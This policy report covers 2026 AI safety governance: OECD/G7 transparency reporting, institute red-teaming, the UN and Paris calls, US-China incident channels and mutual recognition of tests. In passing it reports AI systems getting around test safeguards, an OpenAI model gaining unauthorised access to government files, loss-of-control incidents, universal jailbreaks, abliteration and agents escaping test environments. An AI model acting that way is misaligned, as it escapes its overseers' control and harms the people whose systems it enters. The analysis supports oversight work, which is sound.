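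OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the first 20 reports. Many organisations used red-teaming and AI tools to look for risks. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds at which they would add safeguards, and larger technology companies had more advanced evaluation methods. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts. Adoption of watermarks and similar labels was limited.

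Several organisations found the exercise useful internally because their lawyers, engineers and executives had to agree on who was responsible for what, though outsiders cannot measure this benefit.

The reports were hard to compare. The framework defined advanced AI so broadly that it attracted both frontier developers and small teams adapting models for particular languages. Participants wanted a shared glossary, more structured answers and separate questions for different kinds of organisation. They strongly opposed any ranking of reports, arguing that it would punish honesty. A ranking could indeed place a company that admits to a failed test below one that hardly tested at all, but participants also have an obvious interest in avoiding comparison with competitors.

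The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It has simpler forms and new questions on AI agents, and it separates model developers from organisations that build applications or only use AI. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* reports that more questions now have a fixed set of answers. This should make the reports easier to compare, but fixed answers can hide how thorough a company's testing was.

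The new version is mainly meant to widen participation, especially by small and medium-sized companies. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026). They include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP, the fashion retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were not on the list of pledges, although Anthropic and Google had reported in the first round.

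The OECD encouraged organisations to report by 1 September if they wanted to be in its next analysis. 春夏冬 found that reports from 31 organisations were public on 2 October, so at least 20 of those that had pledged had not yet published one. Seven of the 31 organisations were Japanese, the same number as in the first round.

### Following one claim

Suppose a company claims, "We red-team for biological misuse." Its OECD report and an institute's test can support different parts of this claim.

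OpenAI makes a version of the claim in its published report. It says that it red-teams its models after training and evaluates their biological, chemical and hacking abilities. It also lists internal testing and work with outsiders among its methods, and refers readers to its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on dangerous abilities.

OpenAI has publicly committed itself to a practice and attested that its description is accurate. But the answer does not name a particular model or state the testers' qualifications, how long they had or which attacks succeeded. The description could fit two generalists working for a weekend or a team of biologists working for three months.

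Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is less informative on its own. For most questions, including the one on testing before release, the company only directs readers to the Transparency Hub on its website. This avoids duplication, and the Hub may well contain more detail than a questionnaire would. But Anthropic updates the Hub with each model, so someone who follows the link a year later may not find what the company reported in April 2025.

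The British institute directly examined OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI says it gave the testers versions of its models with some safeguards removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor for such misuse. It also switched off some protections so the testers could examine others separately. Experts in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems then looked for "universal jailbreaks", single techniques that defeat the safeguards across many requests.

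If the testers find such a jailbreak, they have proved that the safeguards of that version can fail under the test conditions, though an outside attacker without the same access might never find it. If they find nothing, the safeguards have withstood one skilled team for a limited time. Neither result measures how much the model would help someone make a weapon, which takes a separate study.

| Question | Company's OECD report | Institute's test |
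|---|---|---|
| Does the company do its own red-teaming? | Yes, if its answer is true | Not directly |
| Did anyone test this particular model? | Only if the company names it | Yes |
| Can skilled attackers get past the safeguards? | Only the company's word | Yes, for the version and conditions tested |
| Did the company fix what testers found? | Only if it chooses to report this | Only if the institute tests again |
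| Does the company have a process for the next model? | A description of one | No |

An institute could also find no flaws because the model knows little biology or the institute had too little time, regardless of the company's red-teaming. So even if the safeguards pass the institute's test, that doesn't prove the original claim about the company's own work. Checking that claim would require inspecting the company's records or interviewing its testers, which neither the OECD nor the institutes routinely do.

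### The ministers' and leaders' texts of 2026

The G7 first brought the institutes into this work at a meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026. The G7's digital ministers (2026) praised the revised reporting framework in their declaration and announced discussions that would include members of the Network and the OECD. The discussions were meant to improve "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks", promote innovation and encourage adoption.

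A risk assessment framework is a method for deciding which dangers to examine and how serious they are. Making such frameworks comparable is a more modest aim than agreeing on common tests, but it is harder than it sounds. Three months earlier, the Network's members had failed to agree on whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how harm could occur.

The G7 leaders met at Evian in June, days after the United States had cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. They adopted nine statements, none devoted to frontier AI. The main passage on the subject is a paragraph in the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including in finance, and asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing and identify best practices. They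 encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more to one another but did not mention the institutes.

This choice of experts makes some sense because banks are a likely target for attackers with better hacking tools. But financial supervisors cannot easily find out what a new model can do. They would need the institutes' results or the companies' own, and the leaders did not arrange for them to get either.

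*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes the leaders as also agreeing to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models and algorithmic systems. That phrase is not in the growth statement and may come from a text on another subject, such as children's safety online, so it is weak evidence of an agreement on testing frontier models.

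The French president, Emmanuel Macron, described a more ambitious plan. He said the leaders had agreed to work on a platform through which democracies could set common standards and share information on the security effects of AI (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). Ministers were to finalise it in September. The Straits Times reported that the leaders had also discussed access to American models for "trusted partners".

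In September Canada proposed something closer to an international testing body. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had talked to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. Prime Minister Mark Carney had compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. That board doesn't inspect banks, so a technology board modeled on it would leave testing to the national institutes and concentrate on common rules and warnings. If the new board tested models itself, it would need its own staff and agreements with the companies, and it would duplicate the institutes' work.

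The digital ministers did not meet again until 20 October, online. Jiji Press (2026), in *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*, reports that they agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks and discussed rapid reporting of cyberattacks that involve advanced AI. France, which chaired the meeting, issued a statement afterwards. 春夏冬 summarises it from the Japanese government's translation:

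- Risks: the ministers discussed misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, as well as unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control.
- Developers: the ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before they put a model on the market.
- Information: G7 members need a coordinated approach to sharing information on risks and incidents.
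- Existing work: the G7 should draw on the Network, international standards bodies, an OECD working party on AI governance and the reporting framework.
- Coordination: the G7 could create a dedicated high-level group, but the ministers did not decide to do so.

The high-level group would connect four existing G7 groups, which cover digital policy, cybersecurity, financial supervision and cyber diplomacy. It could be useful in an emergency. For example, if an institute found that a model could attack payment systems, finance officials and cybersecurity agencies, which now belong to different groups, would both need to know within hours.

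The October statement is the clearest sign that G7 ministers see the institutes' work and company reporting as parts of one system. Yet the discussions announced in May have not led to a published comparison of risk assessment frameworks, and the statement's promise to "consider" is a weak commitment after five months. Two Network members, Kenya and South Korea, attended the October meeting only for the session on protecting young people online. The G7 can reach the Network's other members through the Network, but they took no part in the ministers' discussion of how to use the Network's work.

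The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. The Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI but supports work on measurement, so comparable test methods seem more likely to last under the US presidency than a new board with a say over releases.

### Do the processes complement each other?

In principle, the institutes and the OECD's reporting framework fit together. An institute has the staff to test a few dozen frontier models at most. The framework can cover hundreds of organisations and ask about things no test would reveal, such as whether the board oversees AI risks and what happens after an incident. If reporting takes a company four hours a year, it can hardly be diverting many resources from safety testing.

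The complaint about duplication is stronger for other kinds of reporting. Large developers already publish long documents about each model, and Anthropic's answers to the OECD mostly point to existing material. The OECD also warns participants that a report to it doesn't satisfy the requirements of other frameworks, so a developer that operates in Europe must meet the EU's rules separately, even where the questions overlap. The OECD (2026) hopes to reduce this burden by aligning the questionnaire with several risk management systems, but aligned questions save much less work than one report that several authorities accept.

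A more serious worry is that reporting could become a substitute for testing. A list of companies with their logos under an official brand looks like approval despite the disclaimer, which customers may not read. Ministers who want to show progress can point to a growing number of reports more easily than to a test whose results are secret. The temptation to rely on reports may be greatest in countries without their own institute.

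There is little evidence that this has happened so far. Britain and the United States were testing models before the framework opened and have continued since. The White House cut the American institute's public reporting for reasons unrelated to the OECD. But the 2026 revision has made the framework a weaker check on frontier developers than it could have been. The OECD focused on making it easier for small companies to take part, which may help those companies' customers but gives governments no information about the most dangerous models.

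The institutes' testing and the OECD's reporting process complement each other in principle but have little connection in practice. The OECD's checks and delisting rules do not use institutes' findings, and a company can complete a report without disclosing whether an institute has tested its models.

### What would connect them

Shared definitions would be the easiest place to start. "Red-teaming" can mean an afternoon of trying offensive prompts or a long attack by specialists, and "external testing" can mean testing by a government institute or by a contractor the company chose and paid. The first participants have already asked the OECD for a glossary. The Network's guidance on evaluations explains many of the technical terms, and Network members could help draft the entries on testing.

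A larger step would be for the OECD to ask model developers to cite outside tests. For each major model, a developer could state:

- who tested it, when, and which version they had;
- which risks the testers examined;
- what access they had, and which safeguards were on;
- where to find the results, or why they are not public;
- what the company changed before release, and what it left unfixed.

Version 2.0 makes this easier because it already separates model developers from other organisations, so a fashion retailer, for example, would never see these questions. The OECD has also linked the questionnaire to its online catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI. If institutes listed their public tests there, companies could cite the exact version of a test instead of describing it in their own words.

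OECD staff could keep their rule against judging a report's substance. They would only need to ask the institute to confirm that the test took place and that the company had described the model and dates correctly. The institute would need the company's permission to answer, and it could write that permission into its access agreements. Details of biological tests could remain secret. The OECD has relevant experience from running a long-standing system through which governments accept one another's chemical safety data.

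Another problem is that the OECD asks for only one report a year, while Anthropic released or announced at least four Mythos models between April and November 2026. An annual report would be out of date for most of the year unless developers updated its testing section with each major release.

Better links would not make the tests themselves reliable. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest article for the OECD, the professor and consultant Lee Tiedrich argues that current evaluations often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world, because models get inflated scores or because test conditions differ too much from normal use. The article represents Tiedrich's views, not the OECD's. Tiedrich thinks closing this "evaluation gap" would help policymakers decide faster and could lower companies' costs. Countries would not first have to agree on whether evaluations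 should be compulsory.

The G7's members include the EU, which has a binding AI Act, and a US government that opposes such rules. They could use the same test for different purposes. But a citation in an OECD report would give a test more prominence whether it was good or poor, so the institutes would need to attach their own account of what each test can and cannot establish. Some companies might also stop reporting if they had to list unfixed flaws. The OECD could begin with just who tested which model and when, which would reveal no secrets and would let readers tell a tested model from one that only its company has described.

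## The Paris Call, the United Nations and the US-China talks

In autumn 2026 governments began to seek agreements on frontier AI that went beyond cooperation between their institutes. At the United Nations in September, 22 leaders signed a call for control of frontier models. The same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, the only one of these agreements that mentions the Network. The United States signed neither the Paris Call nor the call at the United Nations.

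### The call at the United Nations

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched their appeal at UN headquarters on 21 September. Stubb's office published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It cites recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and breaking into real systems, and makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
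- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first request goes further than current practice in Britain and the United States, where the institutes cannot require a test. But the signatories did not specify who the "qualified evaluators" should be, so either a private firm or a government institute might qualify. They mentioned neither the institutes nor the Network, although the leaders of five Network members signed.

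The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, encouraged the institutes and the AI companies to engage with the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which had just released a brief on the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). This would make the institutes advisers to the panel, with no formal role in the proposed institution.

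Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared that institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors can measure and seal nuclear material, but an AI model is a set of files that someone can copy. How dangerous a model looks also depends partly on how well testers draw out its abilities. An AI agency would therefore need reliable test methods as well as a right of access that no institute has today.

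The thresholds would be hard to agree on too. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and specifies no thresholds. In the Network's first joint test, three institutes' reading scores for the same model differed by up to nine points. If a score could trigger an international meeting, governments would first have to agree on whose test to use.

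The heads of major AI companies also asked the UN for controls that week, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, was more skeptical. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and hold developers liable. He is probably right about how long an agreement would take, but EU and US enforcement would not give Kenya or Kazakhstan, which both signed, the means to evaluate models themselves.

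### The Paris Call

The second text came out of a meeting in Paris on 9 November. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands also published the full text, with the list of signatories, as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The governments that signed were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, although all three had joined the White House accord in September. China did not sign either text, and no Chinese developer signed the Paris Call.

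| Network member | UN call (at launch) | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No |
| Britain | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| EU | Yes (Commission president) | No |
| France | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No |
| United States | No | No |

Eight of the Network's ten members have signed at least one of the texts, but only Canada has signed both. The EU's absence from the Paris list matters because its AI Office is the only Network member that can enforce rules on developers.

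The signatories made three main commitments. The first is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared standards, tools and methods. The framework should focus on misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories "recognize the role" that existing networks, including the Network, can play in making methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. This endorses what the Network already does but gives it no new task, money or authority. The text also refers to the Hiroshima Process, but it does not mention the OECD, any individual institute or joint tests.

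Under the same heading, the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. This is the most useful promise for the institutes, but their technical staff had found it difficult to agree on such matters. In February the Network's members could not settle how much evaluators should publish or how flexible their report templates should be. How much the signatories publish will depend largely on who decides what is "sensitive", since a government might reasonably withhold a working jailbreak, but a company could also use the word for an embarrassing result.

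The promise seems to cover the companies' own evaluations as well as governments'. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to publish results in a comparable form even though the US government has not. This could partly make up for the American institute's silence about American models.

In the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to maintain ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use, when several of the accidents of 2026 happened. They made a weaker promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already has an access agreement may not have to change anything. Developers only acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a way of stripping the refusals out of an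 open-weight model, and the importance of addressing it.

Third, the signatories committed to sharing information and to early warning systems. They want to classify incidents the same way and promptly exchange information about serious hacking and loss-of-control incidents, but they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for this would help. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could give officials information that model tests would not.

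The Paris Call has no deadlines, budget or penalties. Unlike the UN call, it does not demand mandatory testing, which may be why companies were willing to sign. It is still the better text for the institutes, because its first commitment describes work they know how to do. A first set of results in the repository would show that the signatories intend to keep their commitments.

### Britain and the G20

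At the UN in September, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for a "single set of global principles and standards" and a leading role for the British institute, with Britain as one of the "honest brokers" between other countries, Business Standard reported. The G20 could be a forum for these ideas because it includes both the United States and China, and Britain will chair it in 2027, after the United States.

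The G20 works by consensus, so Burnham would need American consent for even a mild declaration on global standards. Britain would also struggle to look like a neutral broker while its testers depend on the US government's goodwill for access to the models. A shared definition of a serious AI incident would be a more realistic aim. The Paris signatories have said they want one, and the United States and China need one for their own channel.

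### The dialogue between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations, during the eighth round of economic consultations. China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an incident notification system to Vice Premier He Lifeng at a meeting in New York a few days earlier. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* gives as background concerns about cyberattacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure.

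Xi Jinping visited Washington that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's account of two results: a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

The governments did not explain what counts as an incident or which agencies would use the channel. InfoCom noted that the White House had not given a starting date or specified what information each side would share. On 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides were expected to settle the details within days.

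Technical bodies have no visible part in the US-China dialogue. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The American institute does this work, but he did not mention it. Bessent and He Lifeng created the dialogue, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* notes, so finance and trade officials are in charge on both sides. They may bring in testers later, and would probably have to in order to discuss methods in detail.

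It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and The Korea Times had suggested that the White House was referring to this meeting. It is not publicly known whether officials or experts also held a separate session.

The leaders' own meeting produced little on testing. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He did not describe them or say when negotiations would start, according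 to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### What each side says it wants

Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that Trump told the assembly the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. In Shenzhen he again opposed "globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", but said it had "some bad elements" that needed care.

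He has been less consistent about dealing with China. Before the September summit, he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the summit, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress, and he ruled out sharing American advances with a country that was behind. Two months later, he wanted joint guardrails with China.

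Bessent wants the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" while the two countries keep competing. A bilateral channel also suits an administration that dislikes global governance, since no third country gets a say in it and either side can leave.

Xi speaks more of shared duty. At the White House he said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to manage AI for good and keep it "always under human control". In Shenzhen he called for joint work to prevent security risks, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that Xi's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wants more dialogue on technology and AI and opposes turning them into security and political issues.

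Wang probably had American chip controls in mind. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent remotely. According to Mint, Bessent's department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. China threatened countermeasures, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes. Because the AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks, it could end if they do. The AI part of Britain's technology deal with the United States has already stalled over food rules and taxes.

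### Whether Chinese testers should take part

One argument for including Chinese testers is that they could have better access to Chinese models. The American and British institutes can normally test Chinese open-weight models only after release, and when they tested Kimi K3 early, they could run only some of their hacking tests. Chinese testers who worked with the developer could examine such a model earlier and might persuade the company to fix a problem before releasing it.

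The incident channel also needs people who understand the technology. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have to judge quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Finance officials could pass on a message, but they would need testers to explain what the model had been doing and what evidence in its logs supported that account.

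On the other hand, a good test of hacking ability also shows how to get a model to hack. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On that view, any help with drawing out a model's abilities could strengthen the attackers. American companies would probably also share less with an institute if they thought its findings might reach Beijing.

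Admitting China to the Network would raise further problems. The United States might leave, because CAISI gave countering "authoritarian influence" as one of its aims there. It is also unclear who would represent China. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which is not a government body, could discuss methods but might lack the authority to pass on a warning or to promise that a Chinese developer would act on one.

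These objections are strong against sharing unreleased models, unpublished test questions or working jailbreaks. They are much weaker for material that is already public. Canada's institute has drawn a similar line for publication in general. By that standard, several subjects look fairly safe to discuss with Chinese testers:

- what counts as a serious incident, and what a first alert should include;
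- how to report a test, including the model version, the number of attempts and the margin of error;
- how to keep an AI agent from getting out of a test environment;
- whether safeguards work as well in Chinese as in English, without exchanging the prompts that defeat them.

Keeping agents contained may be the best subject to start with. Each country would benefit if the other had fewer accidents, and advice on isolating a test network reveals little about how to build a stronger model.

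None of this requires China to join the Network. Adan and colleagues proposed observer status for particular Chinese scientists and research centres, which would avoid the question of who represents China. If the Paris signatories build their public repository, Chinese testers will be able to use it without being members or observers.

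## Mutual recognition and the case for a framework agreement

A framework agreement sets common terms for cooperation once, so governments can arrange projects under it without renegotiating those terms each time. It could include mutual recognition, under which each country accepts the others' test results in place of its own. The AI safety institutes have neither a framework agreement nor mutual recognition. The Network's 2024 mission statement lists subjects for joint work but does not set the terms.

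There are several steps between sharing a test method and accepting a partner's verdict, and each requires more trust than the one before.

| What an institute accepts from a partner | What it still does itself | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A method | Runs every test | The British institute's Inspect software |
| Results, as extra evidence | Repeats the tests that matter most to it | Findings exchanged under an MoU |
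| Data, in place of a repeat test | Decides what the data mean | The OECD's system for chemicals |
| A verdict | Nothing, within the agreed limits | Security certificates under the Common Criteria |

Published agreements between AI institutes go no further than exchanging test results. The renewed partnership between Britain and Canada comes closest to doing more, but the Cabinet Office describes it as recognizing security practices, not test results.

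### Counting the agreements

Linking every pair in a group of *n* institutes takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 bilateral agreements, while a single framework takes *n* signatures. The Network's ten members would therefore need 45 agreements or ten signatures, and an eleventh member would add ten agreements or one signature. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* counts four newer institutes, in Germany, Brazil, Israel and China, and linking all fourteen in pairs would take 91 agreements.

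The companies face a similar problem. If five developers dealt separately with ten institutes, they would need 50 access agreements. If each developer also released four major models a year and every institute tested all of them, there would be 200 rounds of testing a year. If only one institute tested each model and the others accepted its results, there would be 20.

These numbers make the present system look worse than it is. At least eight of the 45 pairs already have a published agreement or partnership, including one between Britain and France that CSIS mentions. Many of the other pairs may have little joint work to do beyond what the Network already covers, and few institutes have asked for access to unreleased models. Britain and Canada can also sign a bilateral agreement while the United States and the EU are still arguing. A framework agreement would require all ten governments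 to accept the same text, and they would still have to negotiate each project under it.

The burden of repeated testing is a better argument for a framework agreement than the number of signatures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that developers will not want to give each institute access in a different way, or wait through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. A CSIS report that received financial support from Microsoft warned that proving a product safe by ten measures in ten jurisdictions can be prohibitively expensive. Companies have an interest in fewer tests, but fewer tests would also free up governments' scarce testers.

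### Chemicals

Governments have solved a version of this problem for safety tests on pesticides, cosmetics, food additives and other chemicals. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) obliges member countries to accept one another's test data if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The guidelines describe how to carry out particular tests, and the principles cover how a laboratory plans, records and reports its work.

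Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide in Japan and Canada:

1. A Japanese laboratory tests the pesticide's environmental effects by an OECD method. A named study director takes responsibility, and quality assurance staff who are not involved in the study check that the laboratory follows the rules.
2. The laboratory keeps its raw data. Japanese inspectors visit periodically and can compare the raw data with the final report.
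3. The company submits the study to the Canadian authorities, who must accept it for their own assessment.
4. Canadian officials decide for themselves what the results mean. They can ban a pesticide that Japan allows, or require a kind of test that Japan does not.

The OECD's slogan for the mutual acceptance of test data is "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere". "For assessment" means that governments agreed not to demand a repeat of the same test, but can still reach a different conclusion from the results.

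Inspection became compulsory only later, when the OECD's *Décision-Recommandation du Conseil sur le respect des principes de bonnes pratiques* (1989) required each country to monitor its laboratories through inspections and study audits. Each country also had to name an authority that foreign counterparts could contact, and let them ask about a laboratory or a particular study. The accompanying guidance says that inspectors should have no financial interest in the laboratory, the study or the company paying for it. According to a Government of Canada summary, the 1989 decision limited the duty to accept data to tests from countries with such a monitoring authority. A country that does not inspect its laboratories therefore has no guarantee that others will accept their work.

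The 1981 decision obliges countries to accept data that meet the common rules, but only recommends that they use those rules. A laboratory may use another method, but then no other country has to accept its results. This gives laboratories a commercial reason to follow the rules, even though no international body enforces them.

The system now has more than 160 test methods, and the OECD has amended them almost every year. In 2018 its council delegated approval of these amendments to a technical committee. Countries outside the OECD can join under a procedure in the OECD's *Council acts on mutual acceptance of data*. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saved governments and industry more than €309 million a year.

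### Security certificates

The Common Criteria are a shared standard for examining the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, when one country's scheme certifies a product, the other participants recognise the certificate, accepting its conclusion as well as the data behind it. To make certificates acceptable to the others, the countries that issue them supervise their laboratories and review one another's schemes.

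Governments also limit which certificates they accept from one another. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German cybersecurity agency BSI, describes the version of the arrangement that governments ratified in September 2014. It covers certificates up to the second of seven assurance levels, as well as certificates based on a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements that experts have jointly developed for one type of product. The 2000 version had covered certificates up to the fourth level. Governments thus narrowed general recognition, and went beyond it only where they had agreed in detail on what to test.

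Under the Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement*, recognition should rest on the "achievable common level" of the profiles, which are meant to produce comparable and reproducible results. An institute that can test more deeply may do so, but its partners need not accept the deeper result.

Countries can take part in the Common Criteria arrangement without issuing certificates. Cyprus joined as a "Certificate Consuming participant" in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. This role might suit an AI institute that cannot test frontier models itself. But Adan and colleagues argue, in their 2026 study of the Network's joint tests, that access to evaluations can deepen dependence when someone else decides what to test, how to score it and what to publish. A country that only receives other countries' test results would have no say in what counts as harm.

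### Why AI is harder

Unlike a chemical, an AI model may change after it is tested. Its developer can modify its safeguards, give it new tools or replace it within weeks. Security certificates have a milder form of this problem, since software also gets updates, and each certificate applies only to a particular version. An AI test result would need the same limit, and probably an expiry date, because users keep finding better ways to draw out an old model's abilities.

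AI also lacks settled tests. The Network's guidance so far covers only basic automated tests, and its members have got different scores when asking the same model the same questions.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that evaluations cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. Institutes should therefore accept a partner's finding that a model has an ability more readily than a finding that it lacks one. If the British institute reported that a model had broken into a test network, a partner could confirm it from the logs, but if the model had failed, the partner would have to trust that the testers had tried hard enough to get it to succeed.

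Secrecy is another obstacle, because the chemical methods are public while AI testers keep many of their questions private. Commercial secrets can be managed, as they are in the OECD's system, where guidance restricts unredacted inspection reports to regulators, the laboratories and the companies that sponsored the studies. Classified results, such as those of the American scheme of June 2026, are a harder problem. The independent assessors that Liu proposed for the Federation of American Scientists would take no money from AI developers, in line with the OECD's rule on inspectors, but an ally would still need permission to see the results.

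The law also differs between chemicals and AI. Many countries require safety tests before a chemical product goes on sale, so companies save money when a country accepts a foreign test instead of requiring another. Britain and the United States do not require tests of frontier models, so accepting a foreign result would not release a company from any duty. Among the Network's members, the EU has the clearest requirement that could be waived, because it mandates evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models. The first arrangement to save AI companies much work may therefore be a decision by the EU AI Office to accept British or American data.

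One partial solution is for countries to recognise each other's testing organisations before they recognise the tests themselves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of countries' capacity to govern AI, records whether a country's accreditation body has signed an international recognition arrangement. Accreditation bodies check that laboratories and certifiers are competent, and under these arrangements they accept one another's checks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that Britain's accreditation service certify private companies that test AI. A foreign government could then trust that an accredited company keeps proper records and employs qualified people, though not that its test measures the right thing.

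### The risks cross borders

The case for a framework agreement starts from the claim that the dangers of frontier AI extend beyond the country that built it. Governments rarely dispute this. The signatories of the Paris Call say, in the text the Government of the Netherlands published, that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

Not every country needs to test for a danger just because it could suffer from it. If American testers find a flaw in an American model and the developer fixes it, people in Kenya are safer even if Kenya has signed no agreement. It might be cheaper to fund one or two excellent institutes and let every other country benefit.

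Mutual recognition would work if the best institutes shared their findings with the others. The US government now reviews models in secret, but other countries would need to know about any flaw that the developer leaves unfixed. They may also care about dangers the US has little reason to look for, such as a safeguard that fails only in Kiswahili.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) draws on earlier work that gives four reasons to handle an AI problem internationally: harm across borders, the need for compatible rules, unequal capacity among governments, and the danger that developers will move to wherever the rules are weakest. The danger of relocation matters little for testing at present, since most countries do not require tests. Unequal capacity is a stronger reason for a framework than the international nature of the risks, because most governments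 cannot produce test evidence themselves.

### No institute can test everything well alone

Neither the American institute, with its small budget, nor the much larger British one can examine every new model for every danger in every language. CSIS expected institutes to save money and staff by dividing up the work. Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in 2024, made a similar case for sharing results, arguing that this would keep institutes informed even when only some had access to a model.

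Sceptics can reply that most institutes contribute little to work on frontier AI. Two of the Network's members have no record of running a model in any of its joint tests, and CSIS itself suggested that new members should have to show a minimum level of expertise. On this view, a ten-member framework would in effect be an agreement between Britain and the United States.

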